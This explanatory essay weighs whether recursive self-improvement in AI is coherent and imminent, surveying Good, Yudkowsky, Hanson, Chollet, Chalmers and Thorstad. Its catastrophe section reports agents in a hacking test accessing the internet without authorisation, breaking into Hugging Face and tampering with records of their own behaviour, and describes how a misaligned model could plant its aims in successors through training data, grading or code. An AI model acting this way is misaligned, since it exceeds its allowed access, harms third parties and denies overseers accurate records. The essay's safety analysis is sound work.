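# Is recursive self-improvement in AI a coherent threat, and is it near?

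## What recursive self-improvement means and where the idea came from

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to make better AI systems, which then help more in turn. The term covers everything from small help, such as a chatbot writing twenty lines of training code for an engineer, to full automation, in which AI systems design, train and test their successors without human involvement. The term does not imply any particular speed. The loop might multiply the pace of AI progress, add a little to it, or stop producing gains after a few rounds.

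Some writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) more broadly than others. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term for an AI system that develops its own successor without human help. So one person can say that RSI has begun and another that it has not, even when they agree on the facts.

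Researchers disagree about what such a loop could do. Some think it could speed up AI progress so much that the speed itself could cause a catastrophe, because safety research and public institutions would fall behind. Others think this fear is confused, or at least premature. To judge between these views, a reader needs to know roughly how AI progress happens.

### How companies make a frontier model

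A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It consists mainly of a neural network, a huge collection of adjustable numbers that turns an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer). Computers set these numbers through training, without a programmer choosing them. They run large amounts of text and other data through the network, measure how far its predictions miss, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Developers then train the network further on tasks whose results they can score, such as writing working programs.

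"Compute" means computing power. Developers use training compute to build a model and experimental compute to test research ideas, usually on smaller models. They use inference compute to run finished models for customers or their own researchers. These uses compete for chips, so a chip running an AI research assistant generally can't be used for training or experiments at the same time.

A model also needs data to learn from, and a shortage of good data could hold it back even where chips are plentiful.

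The rest is know-how, which includes the design of the network, the training recipe and the handling of the data. Researchers measure it as algorithmic efficiency, based on how much training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If reaching that level takes an amount of compute *T*, algorithmic efficiency is 1/*T*, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026 a developer could match GPT-2's skill at predicting text with about one seven-hundredth of the training compute needed in 2019. That is between nine and ten doublings in seven years, or one roughly every nine months. They acknowledge that the measure is simple. A fuller one would include what models can do beyond predicting text and account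 for methods whose benefit depends on the size of the model.

A developer that doubles the efficiency of its algorithms can train, on the chips it already has, a model that would otherwise have needed twice the compute. Adding chips requires capital, factories and electricity, while a better algorithm requires research and can then run on existing chips. Arguments about RSI therefore focus heavily on algorithmic research, the part of AI progress to which AI systems can most directly contribute.

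### The research cycle and where AI enters it

Efficiency gains come from a cycle of idea, code, experiment and result. Suppose a researcher suspects that a network would learn faster if it were trained on easy examples before hard ones. The team writes code to reorder the data, then trains two models, one with the change and one without, and compares them. The models are small because a full-sized trial would cost too much. If the change helps, the team tries it at a larger scale and, if it still helps, includes it in the next big training run. If it doesn't help, the team has learned something about what to try next.

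Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering (writing code, setting up machines, monitoring training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). It says that big ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind current frontier models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. The more of AI progress consists of such routine work, the more of it AI can take over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this description because it sells a tool for doing the routine part.

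An incident from the same essay shows AI entering the cycle. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at the company. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster, and little else. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, until it found the cause, an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken two to three days without AI.

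Once the fault is fixed, training jobs run again, and the teams behind them get their results sooner than they would have. Results like these shape the next version of Claude, which engineers then use in place of the old one. If the new version is better at finding faults, the next crash delays them even less. The help is recursive because the research it speeds up can improve the tool that provides it, whereas a spreadsheet saves researchers time but is not improved by their research.

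People played important roles in that loop. An engineer decided to give the crash to Claude, and Anthropic reports that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue. Claude does go through the cycle alone on a narrower task. With every release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance here too.

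### From a program that rewrites itself to a company that builds its successors

The argument goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. Ord makes explicit that the design work can repeat. One system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the one before at intellectual work, including AI research. An explosion is not certain, however, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

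Good favored building an ultraintelligent machine early, and his paper's summary opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so. He also guessed that the first one would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones.

The term "recursive self-improvement" came decades later. Cunningham and colleagues say its origin is unclear, but they credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it and say he plausibly coined it. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described a "seed AI", a single program designed to understand and improve itself, which would become superintelligent. In 2008 he defended the idea against the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, and the exchange later became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

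In those posts Yudkowsky defined recursive self-improvement as "an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms". Suppose someone gives an AI the programming task of writing a better method for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI stores its own memories by the old method, it can install the new one in itself and start its next task with a better memory. Yudkowsky did not apply the term to farming or science, because those inventions did not change their inventors' brains.

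Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently sophisticated AI of this kind to pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours. The same posts describe programs that improved themselves a little and then stopped. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, can optimise itself once and gain some speed, but it gains nothing from doing so again. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, went a few revisions further before it stalled. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving system should either stall like these or take off, with very little room in between.

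Hanson's opening contribution to the debate now looks closer to current practice than the seed AI does. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that would use its tools chiefly to make its own tool developers more productive, and would keep the main improvements to itself until it could dominate most industries. He challenged readers to say what would make such a plan believable. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's group, which gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse in 1968. The group built tools to build better tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and, in Hanson's judgement, never came close to displacing much.

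Even so, the idea of a single program improving itself lasted for years. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed types of self-improving software and their computational limits. A wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, suggests that neural networks would be less able to improve themselves than programs built to do so.

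The systems that now help with AI research work differently. They are neural networks that mostly do not edit themselves. Instead, they write code and run experiments inside a company, which then trains a new model. At Anthropic, by its own account, people at first wrote all the code, then began copying short snippets from chatbots. Later, agents (models that can act on a computer as well as answer questions) edited whole files. By mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents. Anthropic placed the last stage, in which models build and train their successors, in the future without giving a date.

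In this newer picture, a whole organisation improves, including its staff, models and chips. One could imagine Yudkowsky's program improving itself in moments on a machine that nobody was watching, but a company's improvement loop depends on experiments and training runs that take time and money. The loop could therefore stall at more points, and it leaves records that people can use to measure it.

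### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In May 2026 Anthropic said that it saw early signs of AI speeding up AI research, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June Favaro and Clark warned in an essay that Claude might one day build its own successors, and argued for having the option of an industry-wide pause. OpenAI had already published its own concerns, as Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) noted, and now reported early signs too. In September Cunningham and colleagues published an analysis of whether AI progress could come to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

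Some people were suspicious of Anthropic's warning. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company issued it just as it was preparing to go public, and *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects comments from observers who saw it as partly marketing. The timing is a good reason to check the company's evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence is wrong.

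The more serious replies raise three objections. The first is that the idea is incoherent. If RSI means only that a technology contributes to its own improvement, then, as Cunningham and colleagues remark, it could apply to almost any technology in human history, and a definition that covers the blacksmith's hammer does not identify a particular threat. The second is that nobody can test the idea. Yudkowsky held in 2008 that past trends are a poor guide because "the future contains a feedback loop that the past does not", and he doubted that simple equations could describe a self-improving AI. A sceptic may fairly ask what evidence could count against a claim protected in this way. The third is that RSI is far off. *RSI Is the New AGI* argues that a great deal of work, and probably a number of breakthroughs, lie between today's coding assistants and systems that direct their own improvement.

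The objection about coherence comes first, because nobody can test or date a claim before settling what it says, including how faster progress would lead to catastrophe at all. The objection about testing comes next. To name the findings that would count against the claim, we need to know how much AI is already speeding up AI research, whether the loop could keep itself going, and what might slow or stop it. The objection about how near the danger is comes last, because whether it is near enough to act on now depends on all the rest, including the parts that nobody has yet settled.

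## Deciding which claim is being made

People who say that recursive self-improvement has begun, or that it is a fantasy, could be talking about any of five claims. These range from a weak claim that hardly anyone disputes to a forecast of one of the most important events in history. Each claim needs its own name, because evidence for the weakest does little to support the strongest, and the weakest could still be true if the strongest were refuted.

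| Claim | Meaning | Still open if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Help | AI does some of the work of AI research | Whether progress gets any faster |
| Pace speed-up | AI capabilities improve faster because of that help | Whether the speed-up keeps growing or levels off |
| Full automation | AI can do all the work of designing, training and testing its successors | Whether it does the work faster or more cheaply than people |
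| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress keeps getting faster while the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed | How long this lasts and how far it goes |
| Intelligence explosion | That acceleration carries AI far beyond human ability within months to a few years | Whether harm follows |

Each claim is stronger than the one above it, and accepting one doesn't by itself establish the next. For example, AI can help a great deal with research without speeding it up much. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, two for writing code and eight for waiting on experiments. An AI that wrote all the code instantly would cut the project to eight weeks, making the team only 1.25 times as fast.

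Full automation need not change the pace of research either. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI that makes improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. AI that only just met this standard could replace every researcher at a company without changing the pace of its research. They add that companies might keep people in these jobs anyway, because of regulation or slow adoption. In their basic model, progress can also accelerate by itself while a fixed number of people still do part of the research, if better AI raises the group's output steeply enough.

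### How people slide from one claim to another

An Anthropic essay defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", which the company says has not happened yet. Much of the essay's evidence is about Claude helping people rather than full automation. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The essay argues that the evidence still implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well. But the evidence it gives there is that each engineer now steers more work than before, which at most supports a faster pace. The speed-up would compound only if it produced a better Claude that increased the speed-up again, and the amount of code Claude writes does not show that.

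Sceptics also shift between claims, but in the opposite direction. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes a loop that "once it begins, continues ad infinitum", calls the prospect distant, and treats the fears around it as unrealistic at best. A loop that stalled after two years would not fit that description, but it could still advance AI a long way. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) ties the term to the "increasing capacity for AI systems to produce code without human supervision", which is a form of help. Its argument against exponential improvement may be sound, but it does not address that kind of help.

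Two papers from 2026 deal with the ambiguity in opposite ways. Ord's broad definition covers everything from gains that fizzle out to gains that explode, and it counts building an entirely new system as well as a system's changes to its own files. By this definition, the process began years ago. Ord's earliest example is from 2016, when researchers used AI to find better methods of training neural networks. The definition is convenient for studying the whole range of outcomes, but the fact that recursive self-improvement in this sense is under way is almost no evidence of where it leads.

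Cunningham and colleagues replace the term with self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is enough to speed up its own progress "without any growth in exogenous inputs", meaning inputs from outside the loop such as human labour and training compute. AI progress has historically depended on increasing compute, so it could speed up for reasons unrelated to AI research assistants. Their definition isolates what the loop contributes. It also lets them derive a numerical condition for the acceleration, which neither of the other definitions would.

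However, their vocabulary can also mislead, because they reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen outside a mathematical model. So a person can deny an intelligence explosion in their sense and still expect AI far beyond human ability within a few years.

### The premise missing from Good's argument

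Good went from a machine that can design machines to an intelligence explosion in a single sentence, with the word "unquestionably" where an argument should be. Written out in full, the reasoning runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
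4. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine can design a better one still, and so on.
6. So there will be an intelligence explosion.

Good left the fourth step unstated. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies it: a machine that is better at design than its own designers should be able to improve on what they produced, including itself. The serious gap is between the fifth step and the sixth. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, imagines a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine in this endless series is more intelligent than the one before it, but none exceeds the starting level by more than about 21%. If every generation gained the full 10%, forty-nine generations would produce a hundredfold increase.

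Good also needs the premise that each improvement leaves the next one at least as easy to make. A better machine is a better designer, but it faces a harder problem, because its predecessors have already made the easiest improvements. If the designers improve exactly as fast as the problem gets harder, ability grows by a steady percentage per generation. Growth accelerates only if the designers improve faster than that, or if each generation takes less time than the last.

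Chalmers's version of this premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

Chalmers's own reconstruction distinguishes three levels of ability. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. If they use machine learning, they can go on to improve the learning method, but if they copy a human brain in software, making the copy more exact won't make it more intelligent. The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument with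 the proportionality thesis added.

All three steps include the condition "absent defeaters", which makes exceptions for disasters, a decision not to build such systems, and active prevention. Chalmers also allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, so a reader could accept the entire argument and still reject the claim that an explosion would happen within months.

For short timescales, Chalmers points to a separate argument about speed, which Yudkowsky stated in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of a designer's working time. Once AI does the designing and runs on the chips it designs, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinitely many doublings. The argument also makes the strong assumption that a chip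 factory speeds up along with the designer's thinking.

### What the thing that improves is

The term "self-improvement" described the seed AI well enough, but it fits less well when a company trains each new model to replace the last. Salvaggio therefore asks what the "self" is. If it is the model, the model is helping to make its replacement rather than improving itself. If it is the company, the "self" includes people, and companies have improved themselves for centuries.

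The claims don't depend on the word "self". Good's argument needs machines that design better machines, whether the better machine is a new one or an altered version of the old one. But Salvaggio is right that it matters where we draw the boundary of the system, because anything outside it must be supplied and may run short. If we draw the boundary around Claude alone, its goals, data and chips are all outside. For self-sustaining acceleration, human labour and compute are outside, and the question is whether progress accelerates without more of them. This makes clear what "self" refers to, but doesn't show that such acceleration will occur.

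Salvaggio's second argument is about where a system gets the information it needs to judge whether it has improved. He compares a fully enclosed loop to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, where the sound circulates until it breaks up into noise. AI agents working together are usually copies with the same training, so they tend to converge on the same ideas. As evidence, he cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the human authors graded the results. Salvaggio writes that, apart from the engineering, the agents "failed spectacularly". They did not take in feedback, and they kept using approaches that had clearly failed.

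Anthropic published an experiment in April 2026 with a very different result. Its agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A strong model trained on correct answers outperforms the weak supervisor, and the company measured success as the share of that gap recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents, designing every experiment themselves, recovered 97%, though the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The two experiments suggest that the agents of 2026 could do research well when someone else supplied a reliable score, but did badly when they had to judge their own progress.

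This tells against full automation in mid-2026, but it doesn't make the idea incoherent. The microphone comparison also assumes a sealed loop, and a company's loop is not sealed. When an agent trains a small model to test an idea, the measured error comes from the experiment and not from the agent's opinion of its own work. (The howl from a loudspeaker is, for that matter, a case of runaway growth, though only in loudness.)

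The worry about copies is stronger. It came up in the discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a 2025 post about a paper by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a colleague. One commenter objected that copies of one AI don't bring new ideas and training, as newly hired researchers do. Davidson's co-author replied that copies can retrain and come up with new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter answered that a company staffed entirely by copies of one gifted engineer would produce groupthink, because every copy would share that engineer's blind spots. Both positions are plausible, and it would take experiments to find out how they balance.

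Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2008 about a much wider boundary. Yudkowsky thought that one AI would pull far ahead of everything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes him as expecting "a fast, local increase in capability". Hanson thought that improvement would spread through the whole economy. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his model was the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improved many technologies over decades, gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, and no single moment counted as the start.

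This stemmed from a disagreement about what intelligence is made of. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson holds that intelligence consists of many tools, none fully general, and that most of the value lies in the more specific ones. If he is right, there is no single deep insight that would put one project far ahead. Yudkowsky thought that a machine able to improve its own thinking would get better at everything at once.

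The two disagreed about where a feedback loop would operate and how fast it would run, but neither showed that the other's position was confused. Hanson's view is compatible with acceleration. If AI raises output, and output pays for more chips and better AI, the whole economy could speed up without any single company pulling far ahead. His view does count against one project overtaking the rest of the world in weeks. The companies of 2026 fall between the two views. Each keeps its best models and methods partly to itself, but all of them depend on others for chips and electricity.

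### Whether intelligence can grow apart from its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky answered for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes the essay at length.

Chollet mainly argues that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence, and people with exceptionally high IQs do not achieve exceptional control over the world. Chollet therefore concludes that adjusting the brain alone cannot make a mind arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt alone cannot raise a factory's output. In his view, civilisation,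 with its books, computers and institutions, is what really improves. It may eventually build an AI more intelligent than any person, but that AI will be no more able than a single person to design something greater than itself.

That last step is the weakest. Building an advanced AI may take thousands of people, but that reflects what human brains can do together, and a system with a larger or faster brain might need fewer helpers. Yudkowsky argues that the same reasoning would prove humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, who also depend on their surroundings. His counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed everything human players had worked out over centuries.

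The example disproves the general rule that no single system can outdo what a civilisation has accumulated, but it doesn't show that AI research resembles Go. The rules of Go are exact, practice games take little computing, and every game ends with a clear winner. A research idea may need weeks of computing before anyone knows whether it works.

Chollet also claimed that general intelligence does not exist, since no method can beat chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that nobody has to solve all possible problems. The real world has patterns, and some methods find a much wider range of them than others do. Humans, for example, walked on the Moon even though they did not evolve to live there.

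Chalmers shows that the argument for an intelligence explosion can be rebuilt without assuming general intelligence. The rebuilt version needs an ability, such as his example of programming, that lets systems with more of it build systems with more still. It also needs some other ability that people care about and that rises with the first. This second requirement is easy to overlook, but AI could become vastly better at programming without becoming much better at diplomacy or medicine. A claim that AI will go "far beyond human ability" therefore means little unless it specifies which ability. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, such as skill at AI research tasks, from the broad ones that effects in the wider world depend on.

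Chollet's remaining argument is about rates. He agrees that feedback loops exist and sees them everywhere, such as in robots that make better robots, empires whose conquests fund more conquest, and investors whose profits earn further profits. But he thinks such systems run into bottlenecks and diminishing returns, and that science as a whole advances at a roughly linear pace. Yudkowsky objects that feedback loops differ enormously in speed, and that a nuclear chain reaction is one too. He also points out that the world economy has grown exponentially, though he broadly agrees with Chollet about the recent pace of science.

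Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree more about numbers than about principles. Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in the design of AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster, with computers but without new physics or biology experiments, and guesses that progress might then go about fifty times faster. He thereby concedes a good deal to Chollet, since about 95% of the extra thinking would be wasted, but a fiftyfold speed-up would still be enormous. The argument from surroundings was meant to prove an explosion impossible, but the question is now how much the surroundings slow progress.

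### Whether the gains would last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes the most careful case against an intelligence explosion. He disputes the growth that an explosion would require, and his case doesn't rely on the idea being confused. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level.

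That growth would have to be extreme. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take twenty years. Many versions of the hypothesis therefore assume much faster growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before the eighteenth month, and goes to infinity at the eighteenth. As a warning about such curves, Thorstad cites a 1960 model that fitted the world's population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

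Several of Thorstad's reasons for doubt concern the missing premise in Good's argument. In many fields, ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of computer chip research fell by a factor of eighteen, and the industry kept chips improving only by putting in far more people and money. Thorstad adds that a single part of the process that nobody can speed up will hold back the rest, and that materials, energy and the laws of physics also limit progress.

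He also notes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather forecasting. At least for the games, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because how fast a machine has improved depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each equal gain multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor.

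Thorstad is more effective against Chalmers. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose design ability was only slightly greater than an average person's, yet he designed a computer where the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries still lay ahead, can't show that the same ratio will hold through many generations of machines. The example also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent and designed no computers. Chalmers can defend a weaker version of the thesis, because his argument needs it to hold only for one type of system and for enough generations to reach the goal. But if each generation improves by 10% and the goal is a hundredfold improvement, the thesis must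 still hold for forty-nine generations in a row.

Thorstad's figures on research are also limited, because they measure what a fixed amount of research effort produces. In a loop of AI systems the effort grows, since each better system adds to the research labour available for the next. Chips kept improving for more than forty years, even as ideas got harder to find, because the effort grew faster than the difficulty. An AI loop could also keep improving if it supplied the extra effort itself. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues derived addresses whether it can do so without more people or chips.

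Thorstad thinks it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, but he argues only that his reasons put the burden of proof on defenders of an explosion, not that they make one physically impossible. He also allows that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas may not severely hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. This concession is important because a dangerous speed-up might require only two or three generations of rapid improvement.

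*Rebooting the singularity* separates a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. It finds the weak version nearly as worrying for safety, with better arguments for it and weaker objections against it. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that the loop could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad's case is strong against growth through many orders of magnitude but much weaker against a brief acceleration.

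### Which claims are incoherent, unproved or neither

The objections do not show that the claim that AI helps build better AI is incoherent or unproved. Even Chollet expected AI to contribute to better AI. It is fair to object that the same could be said of a hammer, but this shows only that help by itself is not a threat.

The claim that the pace of AI development is speeding up is also coherent. It is a claim about measurements, so these conceptual objections don't show that it is unproved. Salvaggio's remark that many tests reward tasks with automatically checkable answers is relevant to how widely a measured speed-up applies, not to whether the idea makes sense.

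The claim of full automation is coherent if the speaker says what people would still do. If people still choose the problems and write the scoring rules, the automation is not yet full. The claim also remains unproved. Chollet's argument that a single AI could never design a better one fails, but the agents in Salvaggio's example had trouble with the judgement that full automation requires.

Self-sustaining acceleration is coherent and has the clearest definition of the five claims. It is unproved, because Good and Chalmers assume that improvement will stay easy enough but do not show it. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that it will stay easy enough indefinitely, but they don't rule out a period of acceleration that later ends.

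An intelligence explosion usually means AI that far surpasses human ability within months or a few years. This claim is coherent, but it is the furthest of the five from proof. The acceleration would have to last through many generations of AI and extend from AI research to other abilities, and a single example from the early days of computing doesn't support either condition. If the phrase instead means infinite ability, an explosion is impossible because physical laws impose limits.

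## Tracing the steps from faster AI progress to catastrophe

Faster AI progress is not a harm in itself. A medicine that arrives ten years early saves people who would have died waiting for it, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, count medical cures among the benefits that an acceleration could bring forward. Anyone who thinks the speed is dangerous has to say what happens between the faster progress and the catastrophe. Written out, the chain has four links:

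1. AI systems gain an ability that could do great harm, and gain it sooner than they otherwise would have.
2. The protection against that harm does not arrive sooner by the same amount.
3. A person uses the ability to do harm, or an AI system does so on its own.
4. The harm spreads too far or too fast for anyone to contain it.

Faster AI progress mainly affects when the ability to cause harm arrives and when protections against it are ready. At any pace, it would be uncertain whether anyone would then do harm and whether others could contain it. So an argument about speed can show that a danger people could have handled at a slower pace becomes harder to handle, but it cannot show by itself that a catastrophe will happen.

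Ord names four ways faster AI progress could lead to catastrophe. Safety research and institutions could fall behind, a misaligned AI could corrupt all the AIs that come after it, each new model could be too big a jump for people to learn from, and the leader in AI could pull far ahead of its rivals. Ord gives these only one paragraph, but Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, argue for most of them at greater length.

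### Safety work that takes calendar time

METR's outside assessment of Anthropic in 2026 took eleven weeks. If the company replaced its model every twenty-two weeks, an assessment of that length starting at a model's release would produce findings halfway through the model's time in service. If AI progress then doubled in pace and each new model brought the same improvement as before, the company would replace its model every eleven weeks, and the findings would appear on the day the replacement arrived. To be as useful as before, the assessment would have to take five and a half weeks.

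AI could speed up safety work too, as Chan and colleagues accept, but how much this helps depends on which parts it speeds up. Suppose six of the assessment's eleven weeks go on running tests and reading documents, which AI makes three times as fast, and five go on negotiating access, interviewing staff and agreeing on conclusions, which it doesn't speed up. The assessment now takes seven weeks, in which the models change as much as they used to in fourteen. That is much better than the twenty-two weeks' worth of change without faster safety work, but still worse than the original eleven. Safety work as a whole, including the slow human parts, has to speed up as much as AI progress does to keep up.

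Faster AI progress is a bigger problem for legislatures than for assessors. If a law takes two years to pass and AI improves at three times the old pace, the law comes into force after as much change as six years used to bring. Lawmakers may also start late. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* suggests that AI already improves faster than most people can follow, so the public and policymakers might not notice even a dramatic acceleration.

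None of this is dangerous unless some harmful ability can take effect without similar delays. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines. A virus copies itself and spreads, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each recipient. But this asymmetry begins only once someone has released a virus. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker first has to get materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Those steps also take time, and governments can make them harder, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

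In computer security, attack and defence are both largely digital, so Chan and colleagues think the two could keep pace. Kapoor and Narayanan offer some historical support. They note that automated tools, which anyone can download, have for years found software flaws on a scale no human can match. Defenders have benefited at least as much as attackers, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan also note that the first internet worms badly upset the balance for a while, and they expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. A hospital has to install a repair as well as find the flaw, and it may not have the staff to do so quickly.

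Of the four routes, this one has the best support, because nobody doubts that some protective work takes calendar time. It is uncertain how far that work must fall behind AI progress before a manageable risk becomes a catastrophe. Developers could also prevent this outcome by holding each model back until the safety work on it was complete, however fast AI progresses, but each of them has competitors who might not wait.

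### A misaligned system that shapes its successors

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned model that helps to build its successor could go on doing harm after people stop using it, unlike one that only answers questions. It might write training examples that favour its aims, give high scores to answers that serve them, or plant a weakness in the training code. Its successor might then do the same when helping to build the next model.

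A fault could spread from one generation of models to the next even if no model plans it. If a model overlooks some kind of cheating whenever it grades a successor's work, the successor learns to cheat in that way.

The deliberate version requires more. The model needs a stable aim that it conceals, enough influence over training to act on it, and developers who fail to notice. It also has to know how to pass the aim on. Developers can't yet reliably give a model the aims they intend, and a model trying to pass its own aims to a successor would face the same difficulty, at least until it understood training better than its developers do.

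There is evidence for parts of this. In 2026 OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on tests of hacking skill, each isolated from the others. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their own behaviour. The incident shows that AI agents can act together outside their limits and try to hide it, but not that these agents had lasting aims. They were also taking a test, not training a successor. Chan and colleagues offer an argument for the decisive step, in which one model's aims survive into the next, but no example of it.

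This route depends on how much of the research people hand over to AI, and very little on how fast the research goes. A company that automated all its research but progressed no faster than before would still run the risk with every new model. Faster progress increases the risk by leaving less time to inspect each model. Automation also increases it, because people who no longer do the research lose the chances and the expertise to spot problems in it. Chan and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to reliably use AI systems to oversee other AI systems.

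The best protection is for people to keep a real part in the process. Narayanan, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is close, argued in a September 2026 post that people do not have to check every task as long as they can step in at enough points. On this view, the human involvement that slows research also keeps it under control. But he concedes that control could break down under "full RSI", a closed loop that runs without people, and he thinks regulators should target it. The post quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until they can do so safely.

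In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are much less confident that companies will wait. They say that companies are not on track to align an AI able to replace their researchers, and warn that using a misaligned one to build its own successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. The two sides disagree about how soon an AI could replace researchers, but they largely agree that letting it run the whole research loop would be dangerous.

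### Fewer weak models to learn from

People learn a lot about AI when imperfect systems go wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face was a serious crime by weak agents, and it led to investigations that may help developers contain stronger ones. Some harms are very hard to foresee without such experience. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, recall that "AI psychosis", a harm they trace to chatbots that flatter their users, surprised most observers. Meanwhile, AI did not manipulate elections in the way many people had predicted.

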